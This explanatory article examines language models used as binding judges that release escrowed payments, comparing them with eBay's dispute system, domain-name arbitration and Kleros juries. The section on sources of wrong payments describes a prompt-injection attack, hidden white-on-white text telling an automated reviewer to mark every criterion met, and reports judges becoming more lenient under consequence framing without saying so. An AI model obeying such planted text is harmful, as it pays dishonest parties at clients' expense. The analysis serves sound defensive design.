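# Language models as binding adjudicators in automated contracts and marketplaces

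## What changes when a verdict releases money

A binding adjudicator is a person, group or program whose ruling decides who gets a sum of money, without further consent from the parties. Arbitrators do this for companies, and online marketplaces do it for buyers and sellers. Some contracts and marketplaces now use a language model instead. The model receives the agreed terms and the evidence, then returns a verdict such as "delivered" or "not delivered". Other software moves the money according to that verdict, without human review.

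The money usually sits in escrow, held by a third party or a program until a stated condition is met. In the newer systems, a smart contract holds the money. This is a program that transfers funds according to its code and runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. The code has no access to events outside the blockchain, so it needs an oracle, a mechanism that supplies information about them. Werbach and Cornell (2017), in *Contracts Ex Machina*, give the example of a farmer whose insurance pays out if the temperature stays above 100 degrees for more than five days in a row. The smart contract gets each day's high from a weather website and pays when the condition is met.

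It is harder to determine whether a contractor used "best efforts" than to look up a temperature, and in 2017 Werbach and Cornell thought computers were unlikely to resolve such ambiguities any time soon. Designers have started to use a language model as the oracle because it will at least return an answer.

### One job from deposit to payment

Suppose a client hires a developer to build a hotel booking page for $10,000. (The dollar amounts in the calculations below are also illustrative.) They agree in writing that the page must take card payments, work on a phone and go live by 30 June. The client deposits the $10,000 in a smart contract. Neither side can then withdraw it, so the developer knows that the money exists and the client knows that it will not be paid out before the work is delivered.

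The developer finishes the page and uploads a link, the code and some screenshots. A language-model judge then compares the delivery with the terms. Such a judge is a language model that receives rules and evidence and returns a verdict. In marketplaces where software agents hire one another, whoever accepts or rejects the work is usually called the evaluator.

Circle's *How to Build a Payments App with Instant, Low-Cost Payouts* (2025) describes a working sample app of this kind for developers, built around USDC, the company's dollar-pegged token. Its contract has three main functions: taking the client's deposit, sending the full amount to the freelancer, and sending the full amount back to the client. Only the AI agent's wallet can trigger the last two, and either one closes the contract. The contract therefore can't make a partial payment for partly finished work, and it gives neither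 party a function for objecting. If the agent does nothing, the money stays locked. A newer version, in the documentation of Arc, Circle's blockchain, keeps the same order of steps and uses an OpenAI vision model to check the uploaded proof against the acceptance criteria.

Other designs delay payment after the verdict. In *RAILS* (2026), a proposed clearing system for purchases by software agents, the first settlement is provisional. A party can appeal within a set period, generally called the challenge window. The case then goes back for verification with any new evidence, and the system must issue a new decision before anything is final. Designs like this often require whoever proposes or challenges a ruling to deposit a bond, which they forfeit if they turn out to be wrong. Where a vote decides the challenge, the share of votes needed to reverse the first ruling is called the overturn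 threshold. Once the window has closed and no appeal is pending, the ruling reaches finality, which means the system can no longer change it, and the $10,000 is paid.

*RAILS* also allows a case to end without a ruling on the merits. The parties can cancel, the deadline can pass with no evidence of delivery, or the case can close as "unverifiable" when no escalation, even to a human arbiter, settles it.

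Existing systems differ a lot in how much of this they include. ERC-8183, a standard for escrowed jobs between agents, has one evaluator and no appeal. On the prediction market Polymarket, if a resolution is disputed, holders of a token called UMA vote on which outcome occurred and therefore which bets win.

### What the judge receives, and why its verdicts vary

The judge's input is a single text prompt containing instructions, rules and evidence. The instructions can be very short. One prompt in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a study of judges that compare two answers, has an instruction to be impartial, four criteria such as correctness and completeness, and a request for exactly one label: A, B or tie. For the booking page, the labels would be "release" and "refund". Software then has to find the label in the model's output, which can also fail. When Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still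 Unstable*, let Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answer in free text, the software could not read about 24% of its verdicts, so the main experiment enforced a fixed answer format.

The same prompt can also produce different verdicts. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every candidate. Many systems then pick a token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token. Even then, the output often varies. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that computers round their numbers, so the result of a long addition depends slightly on the order of the terms, which on a server depends on the other requests being processed in the same batch. If two tokens are nearly tied, this small difference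 can change which one is chosen. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that this kind of variation has little effect on tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but a considerable effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. We would therefore expect repeated runs to give the same verdict in clear cases but different ones in close cases.

Ayyagari's results fit that expectation, although the study did not isolate the cause. It ran four judges ten times each on identical inputs, with the model version fixed and the temperature at zero. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a flip rate of 4.9% overall and roughly 40% on the items where its verdict changed at all. Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its verdicts on the same set, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped between 5% and 10%.

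Small changes in presentation can also change a verdict. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judges on four tasks and found that, on every task, a judge's verdicts matched less often when the request was reworded than when it was repeated unchanged. On one question set in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), swapping the positions of two answers changed 3.8% of Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts and 11.4% of GPT-5.4's.

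A verdict can also change because of factors outside the model. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), which uses a refund dispute as its running example, lists retrieved documents, parsing rules, retries and live data among them. A judge that opens the booking page on Tuesday may hit a server error that was not there on Monday. Saving a copy of the evidence prevents that problem, but a user of someone else's model server usually can't control how it batches requests.

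### A judge that scores and a judge that pays

Most research on language-model judges concerns benchmarks, where a judge grades thousands of answers to rank models. Noise does limited harm there. Ayyagari found that Gemini 2.5 Pro put the same models at the top in all ten runs because changes in individual verdicts largely averaged out, although the noisier Claude Sonnet judges reshuffled their top three or top five in about half of the comparisons between runs. The developer of the booking page has only one case, so errors can't average out. If the judge would approve the page in 60 runs out of 100, a benchmark can record a score close to 60%, but the developer gets either $10,000 or nothing. Taking the majority verdict from several runs would help, but it wouldn't correct an error that the judge makes every time.

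A judge whose verdict releases money may also behave differently if its prompt mentions the payment. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, gave three open-weight judges the same 1,520 responses and varied one sentence about the consequences of the scores. In 58 of 72 comparisons, the judges became more lenient or did not change. The largest shift was in a version of DeepSeek-R1, which labelled 33.1% of borderline-harmful answers unsafe without the sentence and 23.3% when the prompt said that high scores would put the evaluated model in front of millions of users. Its written reasoning did not mention the sentence in any of 4,560 judgments. The study varied consequences for a model, not payments to a person, so the result is only suggestive here, but it is a reason to test the effect of including the contract price in a judge's prompt before doing so.

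### When manipulation pays

Money also gives the parties a reason to work on the judge. Let V be the amount at stake, d the increase in the chance of winning that a manipulation buys, and c its cost. A party that cares only about expected money gains by manipulating when

d × V > c + expected penalty,

where the expected penalty is the chance of getting caught times the loss if caught. With V = $10,000, five percentage points are worth $500. Say the trick costs $50 and a cheat who gets caught forfeits a $1,000 bond. At a 30% chance of detection the total cost is $350 and cheating pays. At 50% it is $550 and cheating doesn't.

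A party can spread the cost c over many jobs. Suppose someone spends $2,000 finding a paragraph that raises the chance of a favorable verdict by five percentage points. On average, the paragraph gains them only $500 on one $10,000 job, but $5,000 over ten such jobs. An automated judge shared by many contracts is more exposed to this than a human arbitrator who hears a few cases a year.

A developer can also manipulate the verdict without lying. Suppose the judge would approve a poor page in one run out of five. If the developer can resubmit it for free and the runs are independent, five attempts give a 67% chance of at least one approval. That is 47 points higher than with a single attempt, which adds about $4,700 to the expected value of a $10,000 payment, only because the judge's verdicts vary between runs. The contract should therefore limit resubmissions.

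*Accord* (2026), a design for paid jurors on the Solana blockchain, contains a simpler version of the condition. It describes capturing a dispute as "priced, not impossible", because an attacker can buy a majority of the stake that selects jurors or bribe the jurors. Applications should therefore only file disputes worth less than the cheaper of the two attacks. This rule is conservative, since it amounts to setting d at 1 and the penalty at zero. When the judge is a language model, an attacker can also try to manipulate it through the text of the submission, and a paragraph costs very little to write. If c is close to zero, the client's protection has to come from a small d or a large expected penalty.

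### When an appeal pays

A challenge window only corrects errors if the loser uses it. Let p be the chance that an appeal reverses the ruling and B the bond that the appellant loses otherwise. Appealing pays when

p × V > (1 − p) × B,

which is the same as p > B / (V + B). For a $100 claim and a $50 bond, p must exceed one third. Now take a client who really was wronged but who thinks, perhaps rightly, that the appeal body gets such cases right only 30% of the time. The appeal is worth 0.3 × $100 − 0.7 × $50, or minus $5, and the client lets the matter go. Some wrongly decided small claims will never reach an appeal for this reason. The formula is generous, too, since it assumes that a successful appellant gets the bond back and that appealing takes no effort. Add $20 for an hour spent gathering evidence, and p has to exceed about 47%.

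For the $10,000 job, the same $50 bond gives a threshold of about 0.5%. Nearly every loser would then appeal, including those who deserved to lose, and the winner would have to wait for the money. Setting the bond at half the claim brings the threshold back to one third for claims of every size, but a developer who lost the $10,000 job would have to post $5,000 in cash to appeal. Small claims also suit a manipulator, who could collect $100,000 by taking $100 from each of a thousand clients, because none of them would find an appeal worthwhile.

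### Recovering money that has already gone

Without escrow, a client who thinks the booking page is defective can simply not pay. The developer then has to sue and prove that the work met the terms. If a smart contract has already released the $10,000, the client has to sue instead, and the burdens of proof and litigation shift to the client. Werbach and Cornell compare an ordinary e-book purchase, where the buyer can still dispute the card charge, with one in which a drone takes cash from the buyer's house and flies it to Amazon. In the second case the buyer is "asking them to return the money, rather than preventing them from receiving it". They expect litigation to move from breach of contract to restitution, the return of something that the recipient has no right to keep. The shift affects the two sides unequally, because a developer whom the judge wrongly refuses payment is in roughly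 the same position as unpaid developers have always been, except that the client may already have the page.

English construction law uses this arrangement deliberately. An adjudicator rules quickly, the loser complies, and a court or arbitrator can later decide the dispute afresh. Thwaites, writing in a trade magazine, sums this up as "pay now, argue later". The UK Supreme Court's *Aspect Contracts (Asbestos) Limited v Higgins Construction Plc* (2015) shows how long the later stage can take. Aspect had surveyed a block of flats and missed some asbestos. It lost the adjudication, paid Higgins £658,017 in August 2009, and sued in 2012 to get the money back. In June 2015, nearly six years after the payment, the court confirmed that Aspect could bring the claim. A payer in this position has six years from the payment to claim the money back, and is entitled to it if a final decision shows that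 it was not due.

Aspect knew who had its money, but on a blockchain the other party may be known only by an anonymous key or be subject to another country's courts, as Werbach and Cornell point out. It may also be unclear who else is to blame. In *Designing Inclusive Crypto-Asset Dispute Resolution*, Arnone and Giacalone (2026) list the software's developer, the platform operator, the supplier of the data and the party that approved the agreement as possibilities. They want human review to be available before any irreversible step. Review is still possible during a challenge window, because the money is in escrow and the client only has to stop a transfer.

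### Four sources of a wrong payment

*Credibly Neutral AI Oracles*, an essay by Gensyn, which designs such systems, sorts oracle failures into ambiguous wording, manipulation of the deciding mechanism, and bad data. The judge's own mistakes are a fourth way for the $10,000 to go to the wrong party, and each of the four needs a different fix.

The rules may be unclear. A requirement that a page "work on a phone" does not specify which phone, so two honest judges could disagree about a page that fails on an old one. The same problem arose in a nineteenth-century sale of cotton to arrive on the ship *Peerless*, when more than one ship had that name. A court can hold such an agreement unenforceable, but Werbach and Cornell note that a smart contract would execute anyway. Clearer drafting can reduce this problem, but a better model would not help much.

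The evidence may be false. If the developer fakes the screenshot of a successful card payment, a judge can apply clear rules correctly and still pay for a broken page. Evidence can also be wrong without fraud. Gensyn reports that in 2019 a faulty feed gave the trading protocol Synthetix a wrong exchange rate for the Korean won, which traders exploited before anyone noticed. Language models can rely heavily on a record that looks official. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), judges checking whether documents were up to date missed faults in the texts when the accompanying record was incomplete. After a warning about the record, Gemini and GPT-5.5 caught most or all of the faults that the incomplete record had made them miss, but their false alarms also returned. They seem to have switched from trusting the record to trusting the texts, without weighing the two for each item.

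The judge may be wrong even when the rules are clear and the evidence is true. Asking it the same question repeatedly is a poor way to test for such errors. In *Reliability without Validity*, the small model Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent of 15 judges across repeated runs on both question sets, yet on the harder set it changed 36.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. Comparing the judge's verdicts with past rulings is a better test, if those rulings were right. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) found that advanced models closely matched the final outcomes of disputed Polymarket questions, but token holders had decided those outcomes by vote and may have been wrong.

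Finally, someone may have corrupted the judge. Human jurors can be bribed or threatened, but the typical way to corrupt a language model is prompt injection, which is text in a submission that the model treats as an instruction rather than evidence. The developer might hide a line in the booking page, in white text on a white background, telling any automated reviewer to mark every criterion as met. Another judge can often correct an honest mistake, but a second copy of the same model, given the same page, may well return the same verdict.

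## eBay and domain names: private rulings that the platform enforces

Online platforms issued and enforced binding rulings long before anyone proposed using a language model as a judge. A marketplace that controls payments can refund a buyer without going to court, and a company that registers domain names can reassign one. eBay and the domain-name system have worked this way for more than twenty years, with people and ordinary software as the judges, so their users have had plenty of time to find weaknesses.

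### A claim on eBay

eBay at first relied on outsiders. In 1999 Ethan Katsh, who ran an online ombuds center at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, started a pilot for its users, which grew into the mediation company SquareTrade. eBay took the work in-house in 2003 and hired Colin Rule to run it. Rule (2017), in *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System*, puts the later volume at more than 60 million disputes a year, with about $100 at stake on average. A staff of 1,000 mediators would each have had to close some 240 cases per working day, so Rule's team gave as much of the work as possible to software.

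The figure of 60 million disputes is only a rough guide. At $100 each, they would cover $6 billion of goods, or 7.5% of the $80 billion that Rule gives for eBay's annual sales, but he also writes that only about 1% of purchases cause a problem. The total may include disputes over ratings, or over PayPal payments on other sites.

A buyer with a problem started by filling in forms. Most complaints about items were that they hadn't arrived or didn't match their description, and further questions narrowed this down (was the item broken, counterfeit, the wrong color?). The software then wrote the opening message to the seller. Buyers couldn't write their own text at this stage, because eBay had found from its data that a hostile first message usually made the rest of the exchange hostile. The seller could reply freely, and the two could try to agree. If they didn't, either could move the case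 to the last stage, where eBay and PayPal decided it. Rule's team wanted a decision at the end because some sellers already had the money and so had no reason to settle.

eBay therefore had to reverse a payment, whereas an escrow contract only has to withhold one. Under the refund policy that ChannelX (2009), a trade news site, described, the seller had a set number of business days to prove that the item matched its description. If the seller stayed silent, eBay would generally refund the buyer and try to reclaim the money from the seller. If both sides seemed to be in the right, eBay might pay the buyer itself. A smart contract that holds only the client's $10,000 can't do this, since every dollar it gives to one party comes from the other. For eBay, which collected fees on its sales, an occasional $100 was a cheap way out of a case that nobody could decide.

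### What software decided

eBay confirmed that algorithms settled some cases by the same criteria as its customer service staff, according to ChannelX's *Computers rule on some eBay UK disputes* (2015). The site's own examples of suitable cases were simple, such as a payment that never came or a parcel without tracking.

Rule's most detailed example is the process for unpaid items, which ran without staff. A seller reported that a winning bidder had not paid. The buyer had seven days to answer that they had already paid, would pay now or did not want to pay. The seller could close the discussion at any point and give the buyer a strike, and eBay's software suspended accounts that collected too many strikes in a short period. Buyers could appeal a strike. The software granted every first appeal without a review, and staff read only second appeals. Since 98% of appeals concerned a first strike,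 staff read only a few thousand appeals a year from millions of cases.

Granting every first appeal automatically saved a lot of work, but it depended on buyers not knowing about it. The code of a smart contract is usually public, so its users would soon learn that the first appeal always succeeds. Forgiving one strike also does the seller very little harm, whereas automatically granting first appeals over the $10,000 for a booking page would reverse every ruling that a loser contested.

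It is harder to establish how many of eBay's disputes ended without staff. Rule's slides, hosted by the US National Archives, give 90% as the share "resolved entirely by software". However, Tsurel, Doron and colleagues (2021), a team that included eBay researchers, wrote that people still resolved most e-commerce disputes because fixed rules could not handle intricate ones. The two sources may have counted different things. The slides also describe the majority of cases as amicably resolved, so the 90% must include many in which buyer and seller reached an agreement through the software without a ruling, and it does not show that a program decided nine out of ten disputes correctly.

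Some disputes disappeared when the terms of sale improved. Buyers and sellers often fought over who should pay to ship an item back. eBay added fields to its listing form for the return period and the cost of return shipping, so that sellers had to consider these in advance, and showed the answers more prominently to buyers. Filings about returns fell by almost 30% in the following quarter, although eBay had not changed how it decided disputes.

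### Buying after a dispute

eBay's executives wanted to know whether all this was worth paying for. Satisfaction surveys were little help, since winners said they were satisfied and losers said they weren't. Rule (2013), in *Quantifying the Economic Benefits of Effective Redress*, describes what his team did instead. It took several hundred thousand buyer accounts that were active in a particular month and divided each buyer's spending in the three months afterwards by their spending in the three months before.

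Buyers who filed no dispute had a ratio of about 108%, compared with about 114% for those who filed one. Those who reached an agreement with the seller had the highest ratio, at about 117%. Even buyers who lost increased their spending more than those who had never filed. Buyers whose cases took longer than six weeks, less than 1% of the accounts, had a lower ratio than buyers without disputes. The benefit also disappeared for buyers who went to their credit card issuer instead of using eBay's process.

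Rule, who by then ran an online dispute resolution company, concluded that a working process makes buyers trust the site. That may be true, but he calls the comparison a "backward-looking A/B test", and nobody had assigned buyers to disputes at random. Someone who is just starting to buy a lot on eBay is more likely to run into a bad purchase, and would probably have bought more anyway. The six-week result has a similar weakness, because the slow cases may also have been the nastiest. Still, buyers had told eBay that they would rather lose quickly than wait, which fits the result. A designer who adds a long challenge window to a marketplace for $100 purchases should take that preference seriously.

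### False claims and complaints of bias

Users started testing each new process for loopholes as soon as it launched. Some sellers completed a sale, kept the profit and then told eBay that the buyer had agreed to cancel, to get their fees refunded. eBay stopped this by asking the buyer to confirm the cancellation. This was an easy fix because the buyer knew the truth and had no reason to lie.

A false claim of non-delivery is harder to deal with, because the buyer making it is the one who knows the truth. Chargeflow, which sells services for fighting payment disputes, lists lost parcels, wrong addresses, delays and false claims among the causes of "item not received" cases, and warns that the claim alone does not reveal the buyer's intent. Tracking helps, but it shows only that a parcel arrived somewhere, not what was in it.

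The previous section's condition for profitable manipulation applies here, and a false claim costs almost nothing to make. If a false claim on a $100 item succeeds 60% of the time, it gains $60 on average, and only the penalty can make it unprofitable. If an eBay account is worth $500 to its owner, a 12% chance of losing it cancels that gain. eBay limited or closed accounts for intentional and repeated violations, so it could deter false claims even when it couldn't prove what had happened to a given parcel. A buyer who can open a new blockchain address for free doesn't face this deterrent.

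Sellers thought the process favored buyers. EcommerceBytes, another trade site, reported the complaint in December 2015 in connection with parcels damaged in shipping. The 2009 policy had already given sellers grounds for it because eBay, unlike PayPal, had not announced that buyers must return an item that did not match its description. ChannelX pointed out that a seller could lose both the item and the money. Rule thought sellers had the advantage because they have more resources and go through the process repeatedly, so a fair design has to compensate the buyer. He also conceded that users rarely saw eBay as impartial, because it set the fees, ranked the listings and suspended accounts.

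Car sellers complained that some buyers would admit the car was as described but threaten to leave a bad review unless the seller threw in something extra. Many sellers gave in because one prominent bad review could cost a dealer who sold ten cars a month more than $1,000 in sales. eBay responded in 2005 by sending disputed reviews to outside evaluators, who could remove a review from the seller's score if, for example, the buyer had tried to extract extra value. The review stayed visible with a note. Each filing cost $130, which discouraged sellers from contesting every bad review.

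Rule's team copied this process from the one for domain names but changed how cases were assigned. eBay rotated them among three outside organizations. In domain disputes the complainant chooses the organization, and Rule believed that this sent cases to whichever one seemed most favorable to complainants.

### The domain-name policy

A registrar is a company that registers domain names for customers and can transfer a name from one holder to another. ICANN, the organization that coordinates the domain-name system, adopted the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP) in 1999. Its main target is cybersquatting, where someone registers another party's trademark as a domain name in bad faith. Holders accept the policy in their contract with the registrar, and this is what allows a private panel to rule against them. ICANN's *Draft Updates to Implement EPDP Curative Rights Recommendations*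 (2026) contains the policy's text along with proposed amendments. The trademark owner must prove that:

- the domain name is identical or confusingly similar to a trademark in which the owner has rights;
- the holder has no rights or legitimate interests in the name; and
- the holder registered the name in bad faith and is using it in bad faith.

Because of the "and" in the last item, some people who use a name in bad faith can keep it. For example, a web-hosting company might register a name in good faith, with its client's consent, and then refuse to give it up after they fall out. One panel ruled for the complainant in a case of this kind, but a consensus later formed that its reasoning did not fit the text. The WIPO-ICA (2025) review is a joint project of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency that handles most UDRP cases, and the Internet Commerce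 Association, which represents domain investors. It recommends exploring a narrow exception, but panels have kept to the text in the meantime.

The complainant files with one of five approved providers and pays its fee. Under ICANN's *Rules for Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy* (2013), the registrar must lock the name within two business days of the provider's request, and may not tell the holder about the case until it has done so. The holder then has 20 days to respond, or 24 on request. Normally the provider appoints one panelist from its own list. If either party asks for three, each side proposes three candidates and the provider tries to appoint one from each set. The provider chooses the third panelist from five names after hearing both sides' preferences. A holder who asks for the larger panel must pay half the panel's fee. The panel can leave the name with the holder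 or order the registrar to cancel or transfer it, but it can't award money.

If the holder loses, the registrar waits ten business days before transferring the name. This is a challenge window, with a court hearing the appeal. If the holder sends proof within that time of having sued the complainant, the registrar leaves the name in place until the parties settle, the suit fails or the complainant wins in court. For cases brought by intergovernmental organizations, ICANN's June 2026 draft would also let the holder ask for binding arbitration. The arbitration would consider the dispute afresh, and the registrar would carry out the result within five business days.

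Losers challenge very few decisions, according to NIPC Law's *Introduction to Domain Name Dispute Resolution* (2015). This may be because the panels are usually right or, just as plausibly, because suing is expensive. In *Repairing Trust in Domain Name Disputes Practices* (2026), Adjibi, Avgetidis and colleagues estimate that a complaint costs the trademark owner about $1,720 without a lawyer and $4,592 with one. They also found that legal fees of around $100,000 were common in US federal lawsuits that followed UDRP decisions. For a holder with an even chance of winning and no prospect of recovering the fees, spending that much makes sense only if the name is worth more than $200,000.

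Registrars don't carry out the rulings very punctually. Adjibi and colleagues estimated transfer dates from changes in the servers behind each name and found a median of 24 business days after the decision. In 172 disputes the change came before the ten-day waiting period ended, which could have denied the holder the chance to sue first. Another 2,751 names, which security tools had flagged as malicious, stayed with the losing side for up to four months. A smart contract would have transferred each name on the eleventh day.

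The system is still growing. WIPO handled a record 6,282 domain disputes in 2025, up from 6,168 in 2024 (Domain Name Wire, *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025*, 2026). These figures are for cases filed, including some under similar national policies. Panels at all five providers issued 8,476 UDRP decisions in 2025, slightly fewer than in 2024 (Domain Name Wire, *UDRP cybersquatting decisions fall in 2025*, 2026). The number of decisions then rose by more than 11% in the second quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, and GigaLaw (2026), a law firm that tracks the cases, expected another record year at WIPO.

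### When the complainant chooses the provider

Providers earn fees from complainants, who can take their next case to another provider. Critics have argued since the policy's first years that this rewards providers for ruling against domain holders, and others have disputed it for almost as long. Outcomes now differ little between providers. In the third quarter of 2025, complainants won 97.4% of cases at the Czech Arbitration Court and 94.0% at WIPO, according to Domain Name Wire's *UDRP decisions up 10% in Q3* (2025). Yet WIPO issued more than half of all decisions in the second quarter of 2026, which is hard to reconcile with Rule's belief that the cases all go to the friendliest provider.

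Adjibi and colleagues looked for subtler signs in 90,153 English-language decisions from 1999 to 2024. They studied the law firms and other representatives who file for trademark owners, because these handle far more cases than any single owner. Some firms moved all their business to a new provider right after a loss. Another 291 alternated between providers, and 169 of them were estimated to be more likely to choose a provider the higher their past win rate there. Together the two groups filed 26,977 cases, or about 30% of the total.

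That is better read as an upper bound than as an estimate. It includes every case those firms filed, even though the average correlation was only 0.35. The model that produced the probabilities also already used past win rates as an input, and a firm might return to a provider for some other reason that correlates with winning. Still, the study shows that many frequent filers behave as if the choice matters, and the same pattern appeared in about a third of represented cases after January 2020.

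Outcomes differ much more by panel size. When the holder took part in the case, complainants won more than 70% of the time before a single panelist at most providers, but less than half the time before three. Much of this gap must come from selection, since parties tend to pay for three panelists when the case is close. Adjibi and colleagues nevertheless favor three-member panels for all disputes, and in their data these panels took only about a week longer. They also suggest assigning cases to providers at random, much as eBay did with its reviews.

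Trademark owners can also abuse the policy by filing claims they know to be bad. This is called reverse domain name hijacking, and panels found it in 26 cases in the third quarter of 2025. Internet Commerce Association's *Implausible Emails and a Two-Letter Domain* (2026) describes a 2026 dispute in which the panel found that the complainant had submitted misleading or unsupported evidence, including an alleged email exchange. The finding is only a public rebuke, and the holder keeps the name but gets no compensation. A complaint costs $4,592, so a company that doesn't mind the rebuke can expect to profit from trying for a $100,000 name if it has a 5% chance of winning.

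The WIPO-ICA review defends the system and finds no reason for a wholesale revision. It cites some 7,000 WIPO complaints that failed, about 500 of them with a reprimand for abuse. The review team could not agree on whether panelists should take cases in rotation, because some members wanted to match them to cases by expertise or language. The team rejected making the loser pay. Such awards would probably need an escrow or a bond to be enforceable, and without one it would be easier to collect from a trademark owner than from a cybersquatter. A paper published on CircleID, an internet policy site, argues that the most useful reform would be an appeal within the system, since some countries' courts offer no way to review a decision. WIPO considered appeals in 1999 and left them out.

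### Language models in refund decisions

Parties to domain disputes have used language models to draft pleadings. WIPO highlights a 2025 case in which the human panel deciding the dispute set out stricter scrutiny for AI-generated pleadings and warned that they "are unlikely to inspire confidence" unless someone has checked them thoroughly.

Some marketplace refunds are automatic but don't involve a language model. Mercado Libre's *Partial refund express* (2025) describes a feature that lets sellers on the Latin American marketplace set rules for partial refunds in advance. If a complaint fits a rule, the buyer gets some money back before the complaint becomes a formal claim. Nobody has to rule on who was right, because the seller has already agreed to the payment.

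Mercado Libre has also let language models decide disputes. OpenAI's *Mercado Libre introduces Verdi, an AI developer platform powered by GPT‑4o* describes a system that mediates between buyers and sellers and can decide cases by itself, bringing in employees when necessary. Within a few months, it was handling 10% of the mediation on one of the company's major sites. OpenAI says Verdi has the potential to handle decisions involving $450 million a year. The page is undated, but the models it names are from 2024 or earlier, so Mercado Libre may have changed the system considerably since.

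One possible component of Mercado Libre's Verdi would pass a customer's photograph to GPT-4o to identify what is broken or missing. A separate component can arrange the return without a person. OpenAI gives no error rate and does not explain how a seller could contest a decision. A customer could cheat by editing a photograph of an undamaged item. Mercado Libre could at least compare the claim with the customer's earlier ones, and it could cover a small loss itself if the photograph was inconclusive.

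## Kleros: paid jurors and escalating appeals

eBay could cover a doubtful claim itself and suspend users who lied. A smart contract can do neither, so it needs judges from somewhere and a reason for them to try. Kleros, a dispute system on the Ethereum blockchain, recruits anonymous jurors online and pays them according to how other jurors vote. Lesaege, George and Ast (2021), in *Kleros Long Paper v2.0.2*, set out its rules and the reasoning behind them.

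### From deposit to verdict

When the parties set up the escrow, they name Kleros as the judge and choose the number of jurors, the specialized court that will hear the case and the possible rulings. For the booking page, jurors might be able to refund the client, pay the developer or give the developer another week. The contract also determines who pays the jurors. *Kleros Long Paper v1.0.0* (Lesaege, George and Ast, 2020) gives the example of a simple rule under which whoever starts the dispute pays. Under a more complex rule, both sides deposit the jurors' fees and the winner gets the deposit back. A party that doesn't pay loses without a hearing.

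To become a juror, a person stakes Kleros's own token, PNK, by locking it up as a deposit. A program then draws jurors at random in proportion to their stakes. In the 2020 paper's example, six people stake 10,000 tokens between them and the program draws five of those tokens. Two of the five belong to the same person, who gets two votes. If the draw ignored stakes, an attacker could fill a jury by opening a thousand free accounts.

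Jurors read the evidence and vote in secret. Each juror submits a coded vote, which they can't change after the deadline, and reveals the actual vote once everyone has finished. In some low-stakes courts, jurors vote in public instead. The option with the most votes wins.

Jurors who voted for a losing option forfeit a fixed deposit. Those who voted for the winning option share the forfeited deposits and the fees. Suppose the fee is $20 per juror and the deposit is worth $30. If all three jurors agree, each earns $20. If they split two to one, the dissenter loses $30 and the other two get $45 each. After an appeal, the final ruling determines who gets paid in every round, so a juror who was outvoted at first can still be paid if the appeal reverses the ruling.

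### Predicting the other jurors

The game theorist Thomas Schelling noticed that people who can't communicate often coordinate on an answer that stands out, called a focal point or Schelling point. The usual example is meeting a stranger in New York tomorrow without having agreed on a place or time. Lesaege and colleagues give the most common answer as noon at the Grand Central information booth. Hochgürtel and Horst Eidenmüller (2026) suggest noon in Times Square instead in their post *Guessing Is Not Judging*.

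Kleros relies on jurors expecting each other to choose the true answer. If a photograph shows a smashed parcel, each juror can expect the others to see the damage and vote accordingly. The deposit is meant to make jurors look at the photograph. Suppose reading the evidence takes $10 worth of a juror's time and identifies the winning side 90% of the time, while a guess is right half the time. If the other two jurors read the evidence, then by the formulas of Lesaege and colleagues, a careful juror earns just under $10 per case on average and a guesser loses about $2. Without the deposit, the guesser would earn about $11, more than the careful juror would.

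That result depends on the other jurors being careful. If all three always vote for the client without opening the file, each collects $20 and saves the $10 of effort. A careful juror who votes for the developer while the other two vote for the client loses $30, unless someone pays for an appeal that reverses the ruling. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) noted that nobody had measured Kleros's error rate, so the claim that its jurors converge on the truth was still a conjecture.

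Kleros's 2018 pilot gives some evidence, though on a frivolous subject. Jurors decided whether disputed images showed a "doge", the Shiba Inu of an internet meme. About 70% of votes were "not doge", so a lazy juror might have voted that way every time. Kleros's *Doges on Trial Part 3* estimates that doing so would have lost 48.9 more deposits than it won. Most cases were unanimous, and a juror who votes with a unanimous jury wins no deposits.

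The pilot also included cases where following the rules and predicting the other jurors' votes could lead to different answers. "Doge" was the title of Venice's chief magistrate, so a portrait of one arguably qualified. A juror who knew this might still vote no, expecting the others not to know it. Another 11 images showed both a Shiba Inu and a cat. Under the court's written policy, an image only had to contain a doge, but after two of these images got onto the list, jurors rejected the other nine. Kleros describes this as a sort of precedent. It made later rulings predictable, but those rulings were wrong on a literal reading of the policy.

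Hochgürtel calls such answers "phony focal points", because jurors earn as much by agreeing on a shared mistake or prejudice as by agreeing on the truth. She also argues that parties tend to settle obvious cases, so the disputes that reach a jury often have no focal point at all. This argument seems right for commercial contracts with two reasonable readings, but less convincing for small online sales, where someone with little to lose may fight an obvious case.

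### How an appeal works

According to Kleros's FAQ, anyone can appeal a ruling. Each appeal goes to a new jury with twice as many members as the last one, plus one, so three jurors become seven and then fifteen. Once a jury passes a size set for its court, the next appeal goes to a broader "parent" court, and eventually to the General Court. The broader court has more jurors and is harder to corrupt, but its jurors may know nothing about websites. Under the General Court's policy, jurors should therefore uphold the earlier ruling if they lack the skills to judge the case and see no evidence of an attack.

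Kleros allows several ways to pay for an appeal. In the one its escrow uses, each side must deposit the new jury's fees plus an extra stake. According to Kleros's escrow documentation, the stake is a percentage of the fees, with separate rates for the previous round's winner and loser. The table assumes a fee of $20 per juror, a 50% stake for the previous winner and a 100% stake for the previous loser.

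| Round | Jurors | Jurors' fees | Previous winner deposits | Previous loser deposits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ruling | 3 | $60 | – | – |
| First appeal | 7 | $140 | $210 | $280 |
| Second appeal | 15 | $300 | $450 | $600 |

The three rounds cost $500 in fees, and a fourth, with 31 jurors, would add another $620.

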